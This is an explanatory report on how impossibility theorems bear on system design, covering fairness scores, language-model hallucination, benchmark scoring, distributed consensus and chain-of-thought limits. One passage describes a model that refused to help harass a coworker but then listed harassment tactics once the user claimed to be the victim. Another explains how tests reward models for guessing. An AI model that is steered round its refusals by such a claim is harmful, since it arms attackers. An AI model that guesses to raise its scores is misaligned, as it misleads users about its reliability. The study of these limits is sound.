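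Laws or professional standards sometimes determine the choice of fairness criterion. Employers or colleges may have to hire or admit equal proportions of different groups. People who design educational tests have long used calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that equal proportions are often neither feasible nor desirable when the task is to assess risk.

The theorems have also influenced the tools developers use. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, report that audits and methods for reducing bias often centre on a single fairness measure, and that most of the methods enforce only one or two. They attribute this partly to the impossibility theorem. One tool, the Fairness Tree, helps people choose a measure that suits their situation.

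It is reasonable to prioritize one measure, but not to ignore the others, and the theorem does not require designers to ignore them. "Pick one", like "pick two" in the CAP debate, wrongly implies that because a system cannot be perfect in every respect, designers should not try to do well in several.

The choice also depends on what the data records. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, but not every crime leads to an arrest. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, the base rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way. Chouldechova's identity still holds for arrests, but a score with equal PPVs may overstate how often that group commits crimes.

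### Nearly equal on several measures

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people need. In the example with two groups, suppose group B keeps its PPV of 60% and FNR of 35%, but group A has a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 40%. The identity then gives group A a false-positive rate of 32%, against 29% for group B. Allowing five-point gaps in PPV and FNR reduces the gap in false-positive rates from 14 points to about three. A designer might achieve this by setting a higher cut-off for group A, although many people would find separate cut-offs unfair in themselves.

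Bell and colleagues studied how much room such tolerances create. They found that if the base rates differ by *d*, and false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy may each differ by up to *t*, then the fraction of all pairs of error rates that are feasible is exactly 4*t*/*d* − 4*t*²/*d*². With *d* = 0.2, this is 75% for *t* = 0.05 but only 19% for *t* = 0.01. They also found many solutions when they replaced accuracy with PPV. They note that base rates in practice often differ by 10 to 15 points.

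Their tests on five real datasets gave mixed results. They tried to select people, for example for a loan check, so that PPV, FPR and FNR were each nearly equal between two groups, such as women and men. For loans in Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they succeeded however many people they selected. For a German exam in Ukraine, where 27% of rural pupils and 9% of urban ones had the outcome being predicted, they found no suitable selection of any size. In a diabetes dataset, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the outcome, they succeeded only when selecting between 5% and 10% of people.

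A small gap between the two rates did not guarantee that a selection would work. Again, none worked for an exam in Ukrainian, where the rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys. The gap was only about six points, but the boys' rate was more than twice the girls' rate.

In these tests, the program that searched for fair selections knew the actual outcomes, which a bank or court does not know when it has to decide. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that fair selections often exist, which is weaker than showing that a model can find them.

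Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, proposed a more practical method that adjusts the output of an existing model. In their experiments, it improved three incompatible fairness measures at once and reduced performance only slightly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites research of this kind as evidence that the impossibility results often overstate the tradeoffs in practice.

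This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that a score can approximately satisfy all their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. With a tolerance of five points, base rates that differ by ten points can be close enough to equal. A designer who knows the base rates can check whether they are close enough before building anything.

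A score that does well on every measure in an audit may still treat people unfairly in some other way. Smola and Smola consider checklists in which each item compares an average across two groups, such as the proportion of people with a high-risk label. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, no finite checklist is enough, because some further comparison will reveal a difference. For example, two groups of borrowers may have the same average income and the same spread of incomes, but different proportions of very poor people. Well-chosen items reduce the largest difference that can remain hidden, and longer lists of them reduce it further.

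The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate labeled only "fair". But its standard is very demanding, since any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, even if it harms nobody. An auditor doesn't need to test for every difference but must decide which ones matter, preferably after asking the people the score affects.

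## What do limit theorems for language models tell their builders?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Several theorems seem to show that hallucinations are inevitable, and others seem to show that language models cannot meet certain safety requirements all at once. As with the fairness theorems, what builders should do about them depends on conditions that people often leave out when they quote the theorems.

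### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the program learns from a huge collection of text how likely each possible continuation is, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give more helpful and accurate answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a limit that applies mainly to pretraining.

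The limit applies to calibrated programs. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. The statements that a calibrated program produces with a given probability appear in real text with about that frequency.

Suppose each training document gives one person's birthday, and 20% of the documents give a birthday that no other document mentions. Then the next document has about a 20% chance of giving a new birthday. If we remove one document at random and treat it as the next one, its birthday is new to the remaining collection exactly when no other document mentions it, which is true for 20% of the documents. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

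A program that only repeated birthdays from its training data would never be wrong, but it would not be calibrated, because it would give 100% of its probability to birthdays that make up only about 80% of those in real documents. A calibrated program has to give the other 20% or so to birthdays that are not in its training data. Birthdays follow no pattern that would separate the right date from the other 364, so nearly all of the birthdays it produces this way are false.

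Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to programs that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With *s* = 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the program gets at least 19% wrong.

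They also proved a more general theorem about errors of any kind. Suppose a classifier sees a true statement half the time and a random false one the other half, and has to tell which it is. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as true whenever the program gives it a probability above 1/*H*, where *H* is the number of possible false statements. Two kinds of mistake can occur:

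- The classifier accepts a fraction *x* of the false statements. The program gives each of them a probability above 1/*H*, so it gives at least *x* of its total probability to them.
- The classifier rejects true statements that make up a fraction *y* of real text. The statements it accepts then make up only 1 − *y* of real text. A calibrated program gives them the same share, which leaves *y* for the rejected statements. Nearly all of that goes to false ones, provided that false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

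The program's error rate is therefore at least about *x* + *y*. The classifier's error rate is (*x* + *y*)/2, so a calibrated program produces falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

The theorem is useful to builders because it distinguishes between kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about who ate what for lunch might appear only once, so a calibrated program would invent about half of its statements about lunches. Titles of published articles usually appear many times, and arithmetic follows rules, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about either. If a program invents article titles, its builders can try a better design or let it consult a database.

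*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework counts a statement as a "fact" if it belongs to the distribution that the training documents come from. Under this definition, a program trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

### Why "must" applies only to some programs

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated language models because it penalises them for giving a low probability to the text that follows. If a model could reduce the penalty by becoming more or less confident in all its predictions, further training would usually make that change.

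Post-training is done for other purposes and can undo the calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training with reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, much as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper never errs if it only has to admit programs from a suitable list, but the program is of little use for most of what people ask chatbots.

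### A truth designed to disagree

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument, which does not involve calibration. They number all the language models in some list 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions in the same way. They then define the correct answer to question *i* as something other than what model *i* answers, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to question *i* must differ from the answers of models 0 through *i*, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

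*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the argument from Turing's proof to conclude that a language model will always get some questions wrong, however large or well trained it is.

But the "truth" in this proof is a function constructed to contradict the programs, and it need not resemble anything people want to know. The same reasoning shows that a pocket calculator gives wrong answers for some function. The theorem therefore does not imply what Xu and colleagues present as its direct corollary, that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as guardrails, databases or human control. Such aids are sensible for other reasons. Flight-control software also fails to compute some functions, but aircraft rely on it because it computes the ones they need.

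Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not apply to a program that never answers questions outside its training data, or to one that gets information from outside sources. They also acknowledge that it does not explain errors on problems within a program's computing ability, which include most questions about birthdays.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many errors can still be rare. For example, infinitely many questions are longer than a million pages, but nobody asks them. The paper proves that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero if the training data is good enough and there is enough of it. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which is about the number of questions a model gets wrong, regardless of how often they come up.

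The positive theorem guarantees less than it seems to, though. It assumes nothing about patterns in language, so in the worst case the training data would have to include almost every question people are likely to ask. But it does show that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the errors users see.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Post-training could remove many errors by training a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

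They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a program is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
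|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

At *t* = 0.75, a program that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some Indian entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Announcing the threshold matters because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to established tests, such as SWE-bench, which measures software repair. They doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many popular tests that reward guessing.

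The scoring rule follows from the short calculation above and does not depend on the theorem about base models. The theorem gives builders a reason to look beyond pretraining, since a calibrated model trained on error-free text will still make false statements about facts missing from that text. Neither result determines *t*, which should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. A person looking for film recommendations can tolerate more guesses than a doctor checking a dose.

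Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on tests. Tests do create an incentive, but developers decide how far to train their programs for high scores.

### How often programs guess

Two months after that paper, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that grading without penalties for wrong answers encourages developers to make their programs attempt every question. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches the rule above with *t* = 0.5. At launch, all but three of the programs gave more wrong answers than right ones.

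The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a program did not answer correctly. The remainder are questions it declined or answered only partially. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the newer program improved mostly by declining more often.

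These figures suggest that builders can reduce hallucinations, contrary to popular belief, and they contradict none of the theorems. Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as a program becomes less calibrated, and post-training can make it less calibrated. The diagonal argument doesn't imply any particular rate. If a program guesses half the time, its builder therefore can't attribute the difference between 50% and 4% to these theorems.

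The hallucination rate can mislead in both directions. A program that always declined to answer would score 0%, and in a September table from Artificial Analysis the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small program called MiniCPM5-1B. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, both the highest results on the test. These figures imply that it got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57%, even though about 87% of its full answers were right. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted nine, as with *t* = 0.9, the same answers would score 79 − 108 = −29.

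Other tests produce very different hallucination rates for the same program. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures reflected its best estimate of performance. A buyer can learn little from comparing that 2% with the 51% from Artificial Analysis without knowing which questions each test used and what each rate is a percentage of.

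Test designers have begun to give models a little credit for not guessing. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, version 5.0 of the firm's overall ranking gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%.

### Advice that both sides can read

Builders also want chatbots to help people protect themselves without helping those who would harm them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to expect, the model listed possible tactics, which a bully could obtain by making the same claim.

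To find out whether cleverer advice could avoid this problem, they studied a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side's best strategy is the one that guarantees it the highest average result, but in large games the players may be unable to calculate it. An AI with unlimited computing power can give them advice. The researchers proved that three requirements conflict:

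- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice lets the defender calculate the defender's best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker still cannot calculate the attacker's best strategy.
- **No situational awareness:** the AI cannot tell the players apart, so both can get the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate anything the defender can, so advice that reveals the defender's best strategy to one of them also reveals it to the other. That strategy shows which options matter. The attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which the proof also assumes the attacker can do. The proof covers only games without certain coincidences that would give the equations more than one solution. If the attacker could not have found the strategy alone, any two of the requirements can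 hold together, because the AI can advise the defender privately, publish the strategy or stay silent.

One of their games shows how advice can reveal information. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and the attacker sends a force with half the guards' total strength to one site. The stronger side there wins a point from the other. A coin toss settles a tie at the first site, and the defender wins a tie at the second. If the guards can be divided into two groups of equal total strength, the attacker should choose the first site two thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. Finding an equal division is NP-complete, so with many guards the attacker may not know whether one exists. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal division if there is one, so publishing that strategy reveals whether one exists.

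Even so, the public advice helps the defender in this game. If an even division exists, a defender who follows the advice wins 1/3 of a point on average, whatever the attacker does. A defender who cannot find the division can guarantee only 0. The advice also helps the attacker avoid the mistake of choosing the sites equally often, which would let a defender win 1/2 of a point on average. The theorem counts the attacker's benefit as harm because it measures what the attacker can calculate, not whether the defender ends up worse off.

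Mattsson and colleagues study how an AI's advice changes players' payoffs in games where the AI knows something the players don't. Suppose a defender and an opponent each look for treasure in one of two places and share it if they choose the same one. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender gets 3/4 of it on average. If the AI tells both players, each gets half, the same average as without advice. In another game, revealing everything does not help the defender, but revealing only the facts that favour the defender raises the defender's average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4.

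An AI that wants to help can also do damage when the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's strength makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. An AI that does know will announce when the defender is strong, because this deters the attacker. But silence then reveals weakness and invites a major attack. The defender now gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing in either case.

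The researchers use the theorem to consider which requirement a builder might relax. A company could learn more about its users by vetting them, by asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer easily, or by encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. But attackers can invent experiences or behave well until they get what they want. A company could instead make its advice less precise, but this also makes the product worse for honest users, and competition discourages it. The paper notes that developers already give only approved users early access to some of their strongest systems, so the theorem helps explain this practice but did not start it.

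In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that more filtering lowered the rate of harmful outputs, but never to zero.

### Forty limits and few changed products

These theorems are part of a much larger set of impossibility results. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 results and conjectures and sorts them by how the limit arises. The categories include limits on deduction, such as Rice's theorem, and limits on induction, such as the no-free-lunch theorems. Other results concern causes that no data can distinguish, goals that conflict, and problems that would take too long to solve. The list ranges from voting and population ethics to claims that people cannot understand, predict or control advanced AI.

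The survey's entries vary greatly in strength. The survey marks Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target) as unproved, and the claim that AI is uncontrollable as proved only loosely and "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use. They conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is a useful warning to anyone who offers such a guarantee, though most builders don't.

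A few of the theorems in this report have clearly affected systems that people use. Designers of program checkers accept false alarms because of undecidability, and the fairness theorems influenced the tools developers use to audit risk scores. It is much harder to name a product built differently because of a proof that AI is uncontrollable or incomprehensible.

Of the results on language models, the work on hallucination has the strongest case for practical influence. A year after OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper on scoring, GPT-6 Astra guessed much less often than its predecessor, as the paper recommends. The paper may not have caused the change, because developers had other reasons to reduce false answers, including years of customer complaints.

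## When is it sound to turn a theorem into a design rule?

Few of the theorems about AI have changed a product, while engineers use a much older theorem to decide how many servers to put in a cluster. This is partly because the models behind the proofs differ in how well they fit the systems people build.

### What has to match

An impossibility proof makes every system in its model fail by choosing what the environment does. The environment is everything that the designer does not control, such as delays, crashes, inputs and attackers. The proof carries over to a real system only under these conditions:

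- The model allows everything that the real system can do. Otherwise the real system may succeed in a way that the proof did not consider.
- The real environment can produce the bad executions that the proof uses. Otherwise the failure exists only on paper.
- The real system has to meet the theorem's requirements in full.

A proof that a design works, by contrast, shows that one particular system meets the requirements whatever the model's environment does. The proof holds in practice if engineers can build that system and the real environment does nothing worse than the model allows.

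The same mistake about the environment has opposite effects on correctness proofs and impossibility proofs. If the model includes an adversary far more powerful than any real one, a correctness proof still holds, but an impossibility proof may no longer apply. If the model leaves out a real danger, the correctness proof may fail, but the impossibility proof is unaffected. This is why assuming a perfectly reliable network makes the 1985 consensus theorem stronger.

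Most of the debate about models and machines has concerned proofs of correctness. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read it, teach it and use it. They thought nobody would do this for long, dull proofs that a program meets its specification. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer objected instead that a proof can establish what an abstract program does, but only observation can establish that a physical machine running it behaves the same way.

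"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) objected that proofs of program correctness are too long and tedious for other people to check. That objection hardly applies to the classic impossibility theorems, whose proofs are short enough to teach in class. Fetzer's objection applies to them in full, because no proof can establish that a data centre's network behaves like the network in the model.

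Lipton (2009) argued in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* that an impossibility proof is only as strong as its assumptions about what is allowed. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but two marks on the ruler make it possible. Lipton also recalls a paper from the early 1900s, whose reference is now lost, that proved no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The proof tacitly assumed that a rocket's mass stays constant, but a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. The proof still explains why rockets drop their empty stages.

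The halting problem illustrates the condition about requirements. The theorem rules out a method that can tell whether any possible program halts, but nobody needs a method that general. Lipton notes that Microsoft's Terminator project has had good success determining whether real programs could hang the operating system.

In theory, agreement requires at least four computers if one of them may send arbitrary false messages. A reader's comment under the same post says that few airliner systems have that much redundancy, because designers use "engineering judgment" to dismiss faults they consider unlikely. This is only one reader's account, but the reasoning is plausible, since faults in that environment usually come from chance rather than an enemy. The reader adds that nobody can quantify the risk of ignoring a fault merely because it is hard to believe.

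In 2003, Michael Fischer, who helped prove the consensus theorem, and Michael Merritt reviewed two decades of distributed computing theory. They counted impossibility results among the theory's most useful contributions to practice, but they also wrote that its models lead to more pessimism than experience justifies. These views are compatible because a worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee without exceptions but doesn't show how often the exceptions happen. An engineer needs the theorem to decide what to guarantee, and also needs failure records to decide how much to spend on spare servers.

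### Changing the model on paper

In *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, Borrill (2026) accepts that the two generals, consensus and CAP theorems are valid, but argues that computer scientists have mistaken a design choice for a law of nature. The choice, common to all three models, is the one-way message, which one machine sends and another may or may not receive. Borrill proposes a different basic operation, a two-way transaction that either completes for both machines or fails for both. No message is ever "in flight", so none can be lost on the way. On this view, retries and consensus protocols such as Raft are mostly patches for a problem that the one-way message created.

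But a transaction that completes for both sides or neither is exactly what the two generals need. Borrill assumes such a transaction, which the theorem shows to be impossible over a link that can fail. Engineers still have to build it from two devices and a cable. A signal takes about 10 nanoseconds to travel along two metres of cable, and a break can stop it on the way. The generals' proof then applies to the devices, with a broken cable in place of a captured messenger.

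Borrill offers a network design called Open Atomic Ethernet as an example of the alternative. Each block of data carries the acknowledgement of earlier data. This avoids sending separate acknowledgement messages, but the last block still has no acknowledgement.

Even a perfect two-way transaction would not get around the consensus theorem. Suppose that computers A and B must agree on a value, and that if both start with the same value, they must choose it. A starts with 0, B starts with 1, and either may crash. Borrill concedes that an adversary can prevent a transaction from completing. If none completes for long enough, A has to decide without B, because B may have crashed. For all A knows, B also started with 0, so A must choose 0. By the same reasoning, B must choose 1, so they disagree even though no message was ever in flight.

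During a partition, machines of this kind would refuse any change that they could not make on both sides. Borrill does not count this as a loss of availability because each side can still do local work. But a customer whose request needs both sides would get no service, which is the loss the CAP theorem describes.

Two-way operations exist inside a single computer. Borrill points to an instruction that swaps the contents of two memory locations in one indivisible step and lets any number of processes reach agreement. But Herlihy's ranking is based on the assumption that memory never fails, and a cable between two buildings can fail.

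The paper's title page names Dædælus, a company whose team has worked on the design of Open Atomic Ethernet, so Borrill has an interest in the conclusion. He is right that each theorem holds only within its model, and better links can make failures rarer. But an engineer can't avoid a theorem's limits by dropping an assumption on paper, because something in the real system has to make that assumption false.

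Physicists have a similar dispute over no-go theorems. Bell's theorem of 1964 shows that a set of plausible assumptions about separated particles contradicts the predictions of quantum mechanics. Borrill notes that the usual response is to give up locality, roughly the idea that distant events cannot affect each other instantly. Letting later measurements influence earlier states instead would also be consistent with the theorem.

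The philosopher Radin Dardashti argues that people often draw too much from no-go theorems, because any of the assumptions may be at fault, including the mathematical framework. In 1967, for example, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time cannot be combined with the internal symmetries of particles except in a trivial way. In the 1970s physicists got around this with supersymmetry, which uses a more general kind of algebra than the theorem covered. Another philosopher, Federico Laudisa, objects that several recent no-go theorems about quantum mechanics rest on disputed conditions, and wants physicists to specify what the theory is about before they prove what it rules out.

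Unlike a physicist, who has to find out which of a theorem's assumptions is false in nature, an engineer can sometimes pay to make one false, or nearly so. Google did this by building a private network that rarely splits. An engineer can also drop a requirement that customers will not miss.

### Five questions

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) expects much more from theorems than Borrill does, concluding that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule". Guo counts a limit as a specification only if designers can calculate in advance where it lies, crossing it reduces performance by a known amount, and there is a constructive rule to follow instead.

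Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication is the model for soundly turning a theorem into a design rule. An engineer can calculate the capacity of a noisy line from the line's properties. Sending data faster than that makes errors unavoidable, while at lower speeds suitable codes can make errors as rare as desired. Even in this case, practical codes came later, because Shannon proved that suitable codes exist but didn't show how to build practical ones.

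Guo finds the same structure in the theorems of Turing and Rice and in the 1985 consensus theorem, but these theorems fit the thesis's own definition poorly, so "every" is too strong. The consensus theorem does not quantify the harm from ignoring it or supply an alternative protocol. Other researchers had to work out what timing assumptions or coin tosses would achieve.

The three conditions do help to separate theorems that give designers instructions from those that only give a warning. But none of them requires a check that the theorem's model fits the real system. A rule could come with an exact threshold, an exact cost and a clear instruction, and still be wrong. Combining them with the conditions for transfer gives five questions to ask about any proposed rule:

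1. Can the real system do anything that the model does not allow?
2. Can the real environment produce the bad executions, and would that take an attacker or only bad luck?
3. Does the product need every requirement in the theorem?
4. Which parts of the rule, including its numbers, come from the proof?
5. Is there a working design that follows the rule?

### A rule that passes

By these criteria, it is a good design rule that a cluster needs 2*f* + 1 servers to survive *f* crashes. The proof relies on a network split that leaves the two halves of a 2*f*-server cluster to decide separately.

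The model allows the servers to run any software, so better software will not help. Extra hardware might help, such as a small machine that decides which half continues, but adding one amounts to following the rule. One failed link between two rooms is enough to cause the bad execution, even without an attacker.

The rule that a system needs at least 2*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* failures is sound for a bank, which has to keep working and can't let two halves of its system record different balances. Amazon's shopping cart didn't need to meet both requirements, so its designers were free to ignore the rule. The formula comes from the proof, but the owner has to estimate *f*, the number of servers that will be down at once. Raft is a working design that uses exactly 2*f* + 1 servers, which shows that the minimum is achievable.

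### A rule that fails

The thesis's main example, which does worse, concerns language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). Guo argues that accuracy collapses beyond a certain number of steps, the "deterministic horizon", that the model's architecture fixes this number, and that training cannot change it. Guo puts the horizon at 19 to 31 steps and advises designers to hand longer tasks to tools, such as a program that solves the problem exactly.

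These numbers do not come from the proof. The theorem shows only that the horizon grows no faster than the number of layers multiplied by a slowly growing function of the width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each piece of text inside the language model. It contains no numerical constant, so it is as consistent with a horizon of 30,000 steps as with one of 30. To get a usable figure, Guo fitted a curve to measurements of twelve language models:

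horizon ≈ 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(width)

For 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives 27 steps.

The theorem and the measurements also use different units. In the tests, a step is a unit of the task, such as one digit in an addition. In the theorem, depth is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) written, multiplied by the number of layers. A language model with 32 layers would therefore pass a depth of 27 before finishing its first token.

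Guo tested twelve base models on adding numbers, checking proofs and finding paths on a grid. All had at most 13 billion parameters, and the oldest, GPT-2, dates from 2019.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a conference paper that shares the thesis's main title, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve language models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The main task was to rearrange a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The horizon, here the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%, was again between 19 and 31 steps. This agreement is weaker than it looks. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the thesis's formula predicts 27 steps, but Guo and colleagues measured 20 and fitted a different formula. The highest figure was 31 for o3-mini, compared with 29 for the larger o3. Guo and colleagues think that o3-mini's way of reasoning probably extends its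 horizon beyond what its architecture alone predicts.

The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the answer has to be. For GPT-4o, the paper's fitted formula for the chance of completing *d* steps without an error is

exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²)

This falls to one half after about 22 steps, but to 95% after only 2.4. Few products can accept being wrong half the time.

On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the language models were right 17% to 42% of the time alone and 76% to 94% with an exact solver. The solver was better at every depth tested, so Guo and colleagues call the horizon a reliability diagnostic rather than a crossover point where tools start to help. The thesis is inconsistent about when to switch to tools, recommending them beyond the horizon in some places and only beyond twice the horizon in others.

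The paper discloses that Wu is affiliated with two AI companies that may have a commercial interest in tool-using systems, and says neither funded the research. In the thesis's acknowledgements, Guo describes working with the same two companies.

The most serious problem is that the proof leaves out a language model's ability to reason in writing, storing its latest result in the text and reading it back. The thesis treats the model's internal signals as a channel of limited capacity that has to carry the outcome of every step. But to add up 2,100 two-digit numbers in writing, a model only has to keep track of the running total, which fits in 19 bits. The conference paper concludes that total capacity is not what limits language models, and it leaves a rigorous link between its capacity theorem and the rising error rate as an open problem.

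*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this task. The researchers gave language models a list of words, each with a number, told them which words to look up, and asked for the running total. In a single turn, DeepSeek-R1 could complete more than 100 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet could complete 432, and GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100. DeepSeek-V3, the version of R1 that does not reason before it answers, failed at even four steps when it wrote nothing out.

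DeepSeek-R1 also appeared in the conference paper, with a horizon of 29. The swapping puzzles are harder, because the language model has to find the moves as well as carry them out. Even so, if architecture alone set the limit, it would not vary this much between tasks.

Training can also affect how many steps a language model completes without error. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. This falls to one half after 69 steps if *p* is 99%, and after 693 steps if *p* is 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy can let the model complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues found that in practice error rates rise during a task, partly because language models tend to make more mistakes when their earlier ones are in the context. Models trained to reason before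 answering did not have this problem.

The thesis's evidence that training cannot help includes an experiment that trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 worked examples. The model's accuracy at about 40 steps rose by 3.2 percentage points. The theorem's ceiling on accuracy at that number of steps is about 68%, before allowing for an unknown constant, so such a small gain hardly tests it.

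Language models have trouble keeping track of things exactly. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a sequence. In every measurement that gave a clear result, there was a length beyond which the count was usually wrong. The median length was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Turning reasoning on left the median unchanged, although the models typically used 224 times as many tokens.

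Dai and Fan attribute this to a lack of landmarks. A written note helps only if the language model can find its place in the sequence again, which is difficult when all the items look the same. On tasks with a running value they could write down, three of the models could handle sequences up to several times the length at which they lost count. The format also matters. One model could count to 89 with commas between the items, but only to 19 with section signs.

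Other exact tasks are still difficult with reasoning turned on. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested whether seven leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict the state of a simulated environment after an action. They were almost always right when the action changed nothing, but were right only 19% to 25% of the time when it changed something.

The advice to use tools for exact calculations is therefore good, but the evidence for it comes from measurements, not from the theorem. Dai and Fan measured how far language models can count because, as they point out, no theoretical result predicts or rules out counting to any particular length. A designer can likewise test the chosen model on the actual task, at the reliability the product needs, and repeat the test for each new version. If an ordinary program can do the calculation exactly, there is usually no reason to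 save it for long calculations.
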